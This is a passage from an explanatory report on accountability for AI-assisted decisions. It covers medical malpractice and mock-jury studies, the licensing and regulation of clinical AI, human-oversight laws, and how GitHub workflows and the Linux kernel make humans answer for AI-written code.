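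According to NHS Resolution, contentious questions in such a case may include whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply independent judgment, whether the use matched the training and regulatory approval, and whether anyone disregarded known limitations. These questions are more about how the AI was used than about the result. According to Clyde & Co, the Taskforce likewise thinks that professionals who don't understand a tool well enough will find it hard to show they used it with reasonable care.

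The same focus on process can leave a patient without compensation from a doctor who was careful. Clyde & Co expect the defence to argue that a doctor who reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong did not breach their duty. The patient would then have to consider a claim against the developer or supplier.

Good records matter to both sides in a malpractice case. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which tools and versions were in use at a given time, and why clinicians followed or overrode a recommendation. Clyde & Co suggest that a doctor who consults a chatbot should also note the prompt and why they agreed with the answer. Missing records may hurt the hospital because, Berz argues, existing case law allows a court to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a party fails to preserve or disclose information it controlled.

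### How little the courts have decided

Almost all of this is a prediction from general principles. Ridley's account of the 2019 analysis noted that there was essentially no case law then. Seven years later, NHS Resolution still states that case law has not clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI tools. *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), from the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, says few cases have reached the courts. For the United States, Bettelheim reported in November, in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), that experts knew of few established precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability.

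German law is also unsettled. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) explains that physicians there may in principle choose their methods freely as long as they meet the standard of a specialist, but that no such standard yet exists for the use of AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a report by Sokol of the first NHS claims in which AI may have played a part. HSJ (2026), a British health service magazine, found that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI, and six more in the first half of 2026. Two of the 2025 complaints led to an investigation, and the Council closed the other six at its first review.

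The small number of rulings is a poor guide to how often AI contributes to harm, because most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, and a settlement creates no precedent. A patient may also never learn that a doctor used AI, particularly if the medical notes do not mention it.

### How potential jurors judge the dosing case

Without rulings to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia and colleagues gave the dosing example to a representative sample of US adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses. Each participant read one version of the case and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The patient came to harm in every version. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults.

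| AI recommends | Doctor | Traditional prediction | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard dose | follows it | not liable | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| non-standard dose | follows it | liable | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| non-standard dose | rejects it | not liable | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| standard dose | rejects it | liable | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Participants judged a doctor harshly for giving the non-standard dose against the AI's advice, as the traditional analysis predicts for any use of that dose. But when the AI had recommended it, they rated a doctor who gave it at least as favourably as one who kept to standard care. The doctor who followed the AI was rated slightly higher in 2020, and the two ratings were statistically equivalent in 2023. Participants seem to have counted both standard practice and the AI's recommendation in a doctor's favour.

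A doctor who rejects unusual AI advice may be no safer in front of a jury than one who follows it, which weakens the case for using AI only to confirm a doctor's own judgment. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may even encourage doctors to accept AI recommendations.

They also predicted that the incentive to accept AI recommendations would grow as AI became more common, but the later results don't support this. Between 2020 and 2023, the gap between following and rejecting a standard recommendation shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Differences in recruitment or question wording might account for some of the change, but these figures show no sign that the public was becoming less tolerant of doctors who overruled AI.

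Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, because medical experts strongly influence German courts. These doctors were more lenient overall than US laypeople, and they considered accepting standard and non-standard advice from the AI about equally reasonable. But they all worked at academic hospitals and may have lacked the experience of the specialists whom courts appoint.

### How potential jurors judge a missed diagnosis

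The distinction between standard and non-standard care suits treatment better than diagnosis. No guideline recommends that a radiologist call a scan normal when it shows a tumour. If an AI tool flagged the tumour, the patient's lawyer can use the flag as evidence that the tumour was visible and that the radiologist was warned.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much difference such a flag makes. Their paper, *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists*, appeared in *NEJM AI* on 22 May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one of the study's two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain on a CT scan and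 the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions. The control condition did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either also missed the abnormality or flagged it, and participants either did or did not learn how often the AI made the relevant kind of error.

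In the 2025 study, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed (reported by Bettelheim, November 2026). Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed it too. They also judged a radiologist who contradicted a correct AI more harshly than one who made the same error without AI. Bernstein suggested that people may overestimate AI's accuracy.

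Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to side with the patient. For an AI that had flagged the abnormality, this was the false discovery rate, which is the share of its flags that are false alarms. For an AI that had missed it, this was the false omission rate, which is the share of scans it calls clear that contain an abnormality.

Even a good tool can have a high false discovery rate, which is the share of its flags that are false. Suppose a tool detects 95% of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of normal scans. Among 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed, it will flag 95 bleeds and 495 normal scans, so 84% of its flags are false alarms. A jury that hears only that the tool detects 95% of bleeds may think a radiologist was reckless to dismiss one of its flags. If the jury also hears that five flags in six are false, dismissing one looks like a normal part of the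 job. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the study, told AJMC that simple facts such as false positive rates can strongly influence perceptions of liability. A defence lawyer would therefore want the tool's error rates for patients like the hospital's, because the proportion of false alarms depends on how common the condition is.

The same group later tested whether a change in working practice could protect radiologists. The study appeared in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, according to Penn State Health's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). An earlier version, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, dates from 2025. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Some read that the radiologist examined the scan once, after seeing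 the AI's output. Others read that the radiologist examined it both before and after seeing the output.

Penn State reported that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who looked twice. Both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion and both patients suffered the same injury, so participants were responding to evidence of effort. Reading twice would give a radiologist an independent opinion to point to in court, but it takes time, and more than half of participants still found against the radiologist who did.

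These experiments fit a wider pattern of blaming physicians. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology. They argue, in a passage Bettelheim quotes, that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls how the technology is used. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the same problem after industrial accidents.

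### What mock juries leave out

A short written case does not closely resemble a trial. Tobia and colleagues point out that real jurors would probably hear one expert argue for taking the AI's advice and another argue against it. Jurors also deliberate together, and one who understands false alarms might change the others' minds. In the radiology experiments, participants knew from the start that the scan contained an abnormality, which makes missing it look worse. Real jurors know this too, so this part of the experiment may be fairly realistic.

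The experiments also begin with an injury and a lawsuit, so they cannot measure how often AI prevents injuries. A tool that makes each missed bleed harder to defend could still reduce a radiologist's total risk of liability if it prevented enough misses. Suppose a radiologist would miss 10 bleeds without AI and lose 5 of the resulting cases, but would miss 4 with AI and lose 3. The share of misses that lead to a lost case rises from 50% to 75%, but the radiologist loses two fewer cases.

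The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages. The 72.9% figure does not mean a real patient would win 72.9% of such cases. The finding that a correct AI flag hurts the radiologist's defence is more dependable, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions and found the same pattern in both cases.

### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. Bernstein told Bettelheim that AI raised this concern because radiologists might order more follow-up scans and examinations, which add to costs and make patients anxious.

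The risk is clearest with false alarms. In the example of 10,000 brain scans, a radiologist who ordered another test after every flag would test 495 patients without a bleed along with the 95 who had one. Some of that testing might be sensible, because a missed bleed can be catastrophic and the Hand test justifies a burdensome precaution against a large harm. The testing becomes defensive when the radiologist is confident that a flag is wrong but orders the test anyway.

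*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful care. To override it, the specialist has to reassure the patient, justify not taking a biopsy and document the reasons, and the patient could be harmed if the tool turns out to be right.

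British general practitioners raised similar worries in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of their views. One feared that a patient would sue "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Patients can now get such a list at home, so even a doctor who has never used AI might have to explain in court why they disagreed with the list.

Fear of liability may thus affect treatment and diagnosis differently. A doctor who expects courts to apply the traditional rule will avoid unusual treatments an AI recommends, while a radiologist who expects jurors to trust the AI will investigate findings it flags. Neither response depends on what the doctor thinks is best for the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the claim that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis, so the size of the effect is unknown.

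The advice to keep good records could add to the pressure. A doctor who agrees with the AI can record the reason in a few words, but one who overrides it needs a fuller explanation in case of a claim. In a busy clinic, ordering the extra test may be quicker than explaining why the patient does not need it.

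## Licences and regulations that reserve decisions for people

Licensing laws and device regulations determine who may make medical decisions and which software may reach clinics, so they apply earlier than malpractice law, which deals with a decision after it has injured someone. Most are written on the assumption that a human will decide, but they differ considerably in what they require that person to do.

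### Who may practise medicine

Every US state defines the practice of medicine by law, usually to include diagnosing, treating and prescribing, and punishes people who do these things without a licence. To get a licence, a doctor must earn a medical degree, pass a three-part national examination (the USMLE) and complete a period of supervised hospital training. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can also diagnose and prescribe, within limits that each state sets. Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe it.

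In most places, software cannot meet the requirements for a medical licence, however well it performs, because legislators wrote them for people who attend medical school and can lose their livelihood if a board finds against them. Many states also bar ordinary companies from practising medicine, so a developer there cannot hold the licence on its system's behalf.

Using the radiologist's tool in the first invented case breaks no licensing law, because the radiologist makes the diagnosis. If the hospital sent the output "no suspicious nodule" straight to the patient, a state board could ask who had practised medicine and under what licence. A company that wants software to make such decisions needs a change in the law or an exemption from it, such as Utah's waiver of some of its rules for AI prescription renewals. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) points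 out that the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe without human sign-off. State law would have to allow this, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would have to authorise the system.

### The AMA's answer

The American Medical Association wants this barrier to stay. In November 2026 it announced a policy titled "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". In its press release, the AMA accepts AI as a tool that can help doctors but distinguishes that role from practising medicine. The association does not issue licences and cannot bind a state, but it lobbies legislatures, and doctors fill most of the seats on state medical boards.

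The policy followed a series of statements over the year. A resolution in June called for laws requiring AI tools to be "used at the direction of the treating physician", as quoted in *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). A framework in August insisted that doctors remain central to patient care, according to Owens (2026) in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The October framework on AI agents was more open. Its principle is that a system can gain authority by proving itself, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*.

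October's principle and November's policy are compatible if authority over one task is different from a physician's licence. A hospital could let a well-tested system adjust insulin doses without anyone calling it a doctor. But if no amount of evidence could ever earn a system a licence, the refusal must rest on something like answerability rather than competence, since a board can summon a doctor and demand an explanation. The refusal may also protect doctors' incomes. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that medical licensing raised those incomes by restricting the number of doctors. Licensing an AI system would greatly increase the supply.

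### The case for licensing AI

Bressman and colleagues argue that the FDA's process is poorly matched to current AI. The agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions, but a single generative model can interpret a blood test, suggest an antibiotic dose and reply to a patient. Different companies may have built the underlying model, adapted it and supplied a plug-in, and it is unclear which of them is accountable to the regulator.

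Their alternative draws on the training of clinicians, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the parallels in detail. The system would sit "AI national board examinations" and then work under supervision in accredited centres, much as a new doctor does in a residency. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow and could withdraw permission if results fell below a threshold. A board would review new test results every year and investigate complaints, and it could put a system on probation, demand a correction or revoke the licence.

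*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposes licences for systems that work with little or no supervision. Bergman's example for Penn LDI was a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

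Bergman argues for going this far because there are too few doctors. AI that makes existing doctors faster can add only so much capacity, and pushing them to see more patients may burn them out. A region short of thousands of doctors gains real capacity only if software handles some cases by itself. For Bergman's rural patient, the alternative to the AI is a wait of several weeks, which is a lower bar than a good doctor.

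The examination is the weakest part of both schemes, because a high score is little evidence of how a system will handle unfamiliar cases. Supervised practice in the clinic where the system will work is much better evidence. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, as proof that a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital's patients. For the same reason, he thinks the federal government's voluntary reviews of powerful models are misdirected, because they assess the model, while the danger to patients depends on how a clinic deploys it.

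Licensing a model is also difficult because its developer can replace it overnight, whereas a doctor who renews a licence is the same person who earned it. An annual test would miss a fault introduced the month after. The AMA's June policies call for audits of insurers' review software whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly, and a licensing board could set the same requirement for the models it licenses.

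*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the first proposal, calls the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and doubts how easily regulators could identify the responsible parties or find the necessary expertise. States may act before these doubts are resolved. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766*, as introduced in 2026, would create a "board of autonomous medical practice" to license AI providers. Bergman would prefer that a new federal office assess competence and issue certificates binding on the states, which would concentrate on supervision and enforcement. Separate tests from fifty state boards would be slow for developers and confusing for everyone else.

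Neither proposal makes the software accountable. Bressman and colleagues' licensing scheme would change which people answer for the work. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under restricted licences and for riskier functions, while developers would become liable where a system had more autonomy, as with lower-risk functions. Suspending a licence would put pressure on the company rather than the model, because it could remove the product from every clinic at once.

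### The American test for decision support

Most software that advises doctors needs no licence, but it may need the FDA's permission as a medical device. Congress made an exemption for some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
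- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

The radiologist's tool is a device because it analyses images, no matter how well its results are explained. The chemotherapy system from the malpractice example may be exempt if it recommends 900 mg and shows the guideline, the trial behind the guideline and the patient's kidney results it used, because an oncologist can check all of that. If it displays only "900 mg", the oncologist has nothing to review and the software is a device. It is also a device if it sends the order to the pharmacy itself or advises the patient directly, because it is then no longer supporting a professional's decision.

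If software counts as a medical device, its developer usually has to show the FDA either that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market or that it is safe and effective in its own right, and must then report malfunctions and keep a quality system. A start-up can avoid the expense of these requirements by designing software that leaves the decision to the doctor and displays its sources. The exemption therefore favours this design whether or not it produces the best care. A system that was right more often but could not show the basis for its recommendations would have to meet the device requirements.

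The difference is sensible because a doctor who can check a recommendation is a safeguard that the FDA does not have to supply. But the condition concerns what the software is designed to enable, not how often doctors open the sources or whether they notice when a source fails to support the advice. Generative AI widens this gap between design and practice, because a model can produce a persuasive rationale that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Links to real guidelines and the patient's actual results are more useful to the oncologist than the model's explanation of its own reasoning.

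The FDA loosened its reading of the exemption in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device, so a developer could stay exempt by adding inferior options. Under the revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes the incentive to pad the list, and it brings exempt software closer to telling the doctor what to do. Developers of software for urgent decisions still have trouble qualifying for the exemption, because a doctor with seconds to act has no time to review a recommendation.

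*New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, which predates the revision, objected that tools combining complex information from several sources might automatically count as devices, whatever their intended use, particularly inside electronic medical records. The 2026 guidance partly addresses this objection, but it cannot remove the conditions about images and independent review, which only Congress can change.

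The FDA has shifted its attention towards how AI medical devices perform after sale. In September 2025 it opened a consultation on measuring their performance in real use, including how to detect a decline when patients, equipment or clinical habits change. A tool cleared on one hospital's scans can get worse even if nobody alters its code. In October 2026 the AMA asked the FDA to vary its oversight of generative AI according to risk.

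### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law approaches the matter from the overseer's side. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems and requires developers to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

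- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

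For a radiologist, these duties mean that the developer should disclose if the tool performs poorly on small nodules near the heart, and that the hospital's software must accept a report that contradicts the tool. The stop button matters less for this tool than for an agent that books tests and changes prescriptions over several hours. Stopping that agent "safely" might mean finishing or cancelling a half-entered prescription, since leaving it in the record could be worse.

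Article 14 requires the developer to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. It does not require them to be free of it, which would be impossible, or require a person to approve every output. A warning in a training course might partly meet the developer's duty without changing what a tired doctor does at the end of a shift. Article 26 is more practical and requires organisations using a high-risk system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that allowed thirty seconds a scan would struggle to show that it had provided that support.

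These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. So Article 14 does not yet protect the patient in the first invented case, even in Europe.

Most diagnostic software will fall under the later date, because EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess it. The Act's own list includes systems that triage emergency patients, decide eligibility for public health benefits or set health insurance prices. Ordinary coding assistants are not on the list, so the agent that edited eleven payroll files would fall outside Article 14, and the engineer who merged the change would get no legal right to a stop button. Article 14 would apply if an employer used AI to evaluate its engineers' performance,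 or if a developer's AI controlled safety in an electricity network, whatever tools the developer had used to write the code. Few engineers need a licence either, so employers and customers set almost all the rules on who may merge a change.

### State laws that require a clinician

Some US states go further than Article 14 by specifying who must decide. California's law on health insurers, in force since January 2025, provides that a determination of medical necessity "shall be made only by a licensed physician" or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law does not prohibit software from approving care, which makes sense because a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment, while the insurer bears the cost of a mistaken approval.

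Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity and to exercise "independent medical judgment". A 2025 Illinois law allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work, but forbids them to let it "make independent therapeutic decisions" or talk to clients as a therapist would. Therapists must review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

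The AMA's June policies would extend the insurance rule more widely. The AMA opposes replacing a physician's review of coverage with autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, and it asks insurers to disclose the logic, data and guidelines behind a refusal. Disclosure may prove the more useful of the two measures, because a patient's own doctor can contest a stated reason but can do little knowing only that a physician signed the denial.

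### Does a required human check anything?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that rules like these can make matters worse. It examines 41 policies, some of which restrict decisions made solely by machine, while others protect officials' discretion to overrule the machine or require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to spot an algorithm's errors, and the research Green reviewed suggests that people mostly cannot do so reliably. He also argues that requiring human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm, point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, and blame that reviewer when things go wrong, which would give legal approval to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

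In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine care. If ProPublica's figures are right, a licensed doctor made every decision but hardly any of them involved medical judgment, which would still satisfy a rule that required only a doctor's decision. Arizona's wording would be harder to satisfy, but someone would have to check the timing records to know whether an insurer had complied.

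Similar doubts apply to AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) criticises governance frameworks, including the EU's, for assuming that oversight is feasible and not working out what it involves. Someone supervising an agent has to assess its actions along the way as well as its final output, which is more work than checking a single recommendation.

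Requiring a human decision arguably does some good even when the checking is poor. Cigna's doctors were identifiable and licensed, so a board could have asked each of them to justify a denial, and a court could have questioned them under oath. The requirement also makes refusals more expensive, so an insurer that must pay a doctor for ten minutes of real review each time will refuse less often than one whose software can do it for nothing. Both benefits depend on enforcement, though, and neither helps much with an error that a diligent reviewer could not have seen.

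Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adoption. He does not conclude that they should let algorithms decide alone. His evidence comes from government, where an official may know little about how a risk score works. A specialist reading a scan has more to contribute. A hospital could measure that advantage by slipping scans with known tumours into the ordinary queue, supplying a wrong "no suspicious nodule" with some of them, and counting how many of the tumours its radiologists catch at their normal pace. The test would take a few hours of the radiologists' time, but neither the FDA's exemption nor the three state laws require it.

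## How software teams make a person answer for AI-written code

Companies and open-source projects enforce many of their rules on merging code through the service that stores it, which they can set to block a change until a particular person approves it.

### One change from request to repair

Suppose the payroll company in the second invented case keeps its code on GitHub and uses GitHub's Copilot agent. The engineer writes an issue, a description of a task, asking the agent to round overtime to the nearest quarter-hour, but forgets the two customers with the old union agreement. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change with its own page for comments and approvals. The new tests in the pull request check for quarter-hour rounding for every customer, so they pass. The engineer merges the change, and the product underpays those two customers' workers.

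Farrag and Saber read the documentation of four coding agents and the terms of seven providers, then mapped responsibility for nine events in this kind of work, from assigning the task to deployment. The table applies their findings on Copilot to the payroll change. The incident review and the last column follow ordinary company practice, because the map ends at deployment and the providers' terms make the customer responsible for all output at every event.

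| Step | Who decides | Record left | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | the engineer, who needs permission to change the code | the issue and its assignment to the agent | the engineer |
| Generated code | the agent, within the task | a signed commit (a saved set of edits) with the agent as author and the engineer as co-author, linked to a log of the agent's session | the engineer |
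| Tests | the agent writes them and a person allows them to run | the test results | the engineer |
| Review | a colleague, if the company requires one | comments or an approval, if the colleague submits any | the colleague and the engineer |
| Merge | the engineer | the merge, with a name and a time | the engineer |
| Deployment | nobody separately, because merged code goes live automatically | the release log | the team that runs the product |
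| Incident review | the team's manager | a written account and a list of repairs | the company, to its customers |

The error began in the task description, which only the engineer checked. Copilot's plan is visible during the session, but the agent can proceed without approval. Melo imagines an agent that fixes a fault in a refund system and lists one assumption for the developer to confirm, that every legitimate request identifies the payer. If the payroll pull request had similarly listed the assumption that all customers use the same rounding rule, the engineer might have remembered the union agreement.

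The tests were falsely reassuring because the agent wrote them from the same mistaken instruction as the code. By default, GitHub does not run automated checks on the agent's pull request until a person with permission clicks a button. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but Farrag and Saber point out that someone can click the button without reading any of it.

Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, recommends that authors give reviewers the purpose of a change in a sentence or two, proof that it works, its level of risk and which parts AI wrote, and one or two points on which they want a human opinion. An author who cannot supply these does not understand the change well enough to ask for approval. Choosing points for a human opinion might have led the payroll engineer to ask a colleague who handles customer contracts whether the rounding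 rule had exceptions. Osmani also describes how the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected a 13,000-line pull request written by AI because nobody had time to review so much code, though the code was not necessarily bad. Rejecting a change for its size is a simple way for a team to avoid answering for work that nobody has checked.

Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull request. The person who gave it the task cannot supply a required approval either, so a second person has to look at the change. But this protection applies only if the company has switched on required approvals, and Farrag and Saber infer from GitHub's instructions that they start switched off. The payroll company left them off, so the engineer who described the task also made the final decision. (Companies can also set Cursor, and since September 2026 GitHub, to let an AI system give the approval.)

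Across the four tools and GitHub's own controls, Farrag and Saber found fifteen mechanisms that block work until a check takes place. Customers can switch off, leave off, or exempt some people from all but two of them. A manager who left required approvals off therefore shares accountability for a bad change that one engineer merged alone.

After a failure, many software companies hold a "blameless" review. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016), a Google handbook on running large systems, recommends that reviewers assume everyone acted in good faith on the information they had, and look for causes that the company can fix. The engineer is not punished but remains accountable, because they still have to explain what they read and why they merged the change. For the payroll error, the review would probably lead to a written list of customers' rounding rules, tests based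 on that list, and a required second approval. It would also make the engineer less likely to take all the blame in the way Elish describes. That protection depends on the employer's goodwill, and it doesn't reduce what the company owes its customers.

### What the records can prove

The payroll company might need to reconstruct the decision months later, when a customer disputes the underpayment. Farrag and Saber found no record, at any event in the four tools, that anyone had done the checking the terms require. GitHub's audit log keeps a review for 180 days and does not distinguish an approval from a comment-only review. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, the documented records cannot show who endorsed a change or on what basis. They are too pessimistic about identifying the approver, because the pull request's page ordinarily still shows who approved it, but the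 reviewer's reasons are lost unless somebody wrote them down.

The same gap appears in real projects. Farrag and Saber cite work by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 pull requests written by agents. Of those that developers merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. An engineer can read every line and merge without comment, so a missing trace does not prove that nobody read the code. But that engineer, like a radiologist who left no notes, would have little evidence of the review to show an investigator.

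The recorded author of AI-written work also varies by tool. Copilot's commits list it as the author and the human as co-author. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, posts replies to reviewers under the human's own account, marked only by a label in the text. Users can also turn off the line that credits it on commits. An investigator who relied on account names alone could easily attribute an agent's writing to a person.

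### The Linux kernel's signature rule

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and many of the world's servers. Its contributors work for hundreds of different employers or for nobody, so the project cannot rely on managers to hold them accountable. Instead, each contribution must carry a "Signed-off-by" line with the name of a person who certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement in use since 2004. That person certifies that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence, but not that the code works.

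In late 2025 the Linux kernel's senior developers agreed that a human must be accountable for every change, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). They also agreed that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. The written rule came with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel documentation, says that AI agents must not add the Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the statement it represents. The human submitter has to review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility for the contribution.

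The first version also asked contributors to name the AI tool and model in a separate "Assisted-by" line. That requirement lasted only a few months. In July, Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model), because naming products advertised proprietary software and added little useful information. The project adopted that wording. Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the line, partly because many people ignored it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the project should get people to follow the rule, since he wanted to know when somebody had used an LLM (quoted in Koolstra, 2026).

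By October Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). About 10% of the 18,533 changes made so far for Linux 7.3 carried the line, but developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors did not know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could learn almost nothing from a missing line. By November the Linux kernel documentation no longer required contributors to name the AI in this way, but a human still has to sign.

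Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued during the October discussion that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, thought that clear expectations about AI were worth stating even if some people ignored them. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor produced a change, but they decided that contributors should disclose this in the covering letter, not the permanent change history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that once the label is gone, nobody can easily tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. This is a good objection for anyone trying to learn which tools cause which errors, but it has less force on accountability, because the person who signed the change is responsible for the defect either way.

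The Linux kernel documentation also requires an AI assistant used to look for bugs to try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it could not test. The assistant then leaves the result for a human to review and "must never send anything itself". The document explains that maintainers currently waste too much time on unverified reports. These steps move the work of checking from the maintainer to the person who ran the assistant, who will also be the one to sign.

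The kernel project has no way to verify that a signer read the code, and It's FOSS notes that Sasha Levin, who took on writing the policy, did not commit to enforcing it. The main sanction is probably damage to the signer's reputation. Maintainers decide whose changes to accept, and they are likely to distrust or ignore submissions from someone who repeatedly signs poor code.

### A project that refused AI code

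QEMU, an open-source program that imitates one computer on another, uses the same certificate as the kernel but drew the opposite conclusion. In June 2025 it adopted a policy of declining any contribution that maintainers believed contained or derived from AI-generated code. The project reasoned that the copyright and licence status of AI output was too unsettled for contributors to certify credibly that they had the right to submit it. Developers could still use AI for research or debugging if none of its output went into the contribution, and they could ask for an exception.

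The two projects disagreed about whether contributors can honestly certify AI-written code. The kernel project lets contributors judge this for themselves and holds them to what they sign, while QEMU decided that, in general, they could not. QEMU's ban protects the project better if courts later find that some AI output infringes copyright, and it gives maintainers a quick reason to reject obvious cases without reviewing thousands of lines. But the ban is hard to enforce, because maintainers cannot reliably tell from the code whether AI wrote it, and the kernel's experience with labels suggests that many contributors would not disclose that they used AI.

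### What developers at Microsoft and Pfizer want

Companies employ their developers, so they can impose stricter controls than a volunteer project can. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) studied which controls developers want. In 2025 they asked 860 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work, and condensed the answers into 35 guidelines. In August and September 2026, a separate group of 258 developers answered whether each guideline was clearly worded, whether it applied to their work and whether they wanted to adopt it. Of these developers, 217 worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer.

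One guideline would prohibit AI from changing production environments, critical infrastructure, security settings or access controls on its own. Excluding "unsure" answers, 91% of respondents said it applied to their work and 86% wanted to adopt it. The 86% is the better measure of support, since a developer could find a rule relevant and still dislike it. A separate guideline would prohibit AI from making emergency decisions or communicating with stakeholders on its own, and 81% found it relevant while 84% wanted to adopt it.

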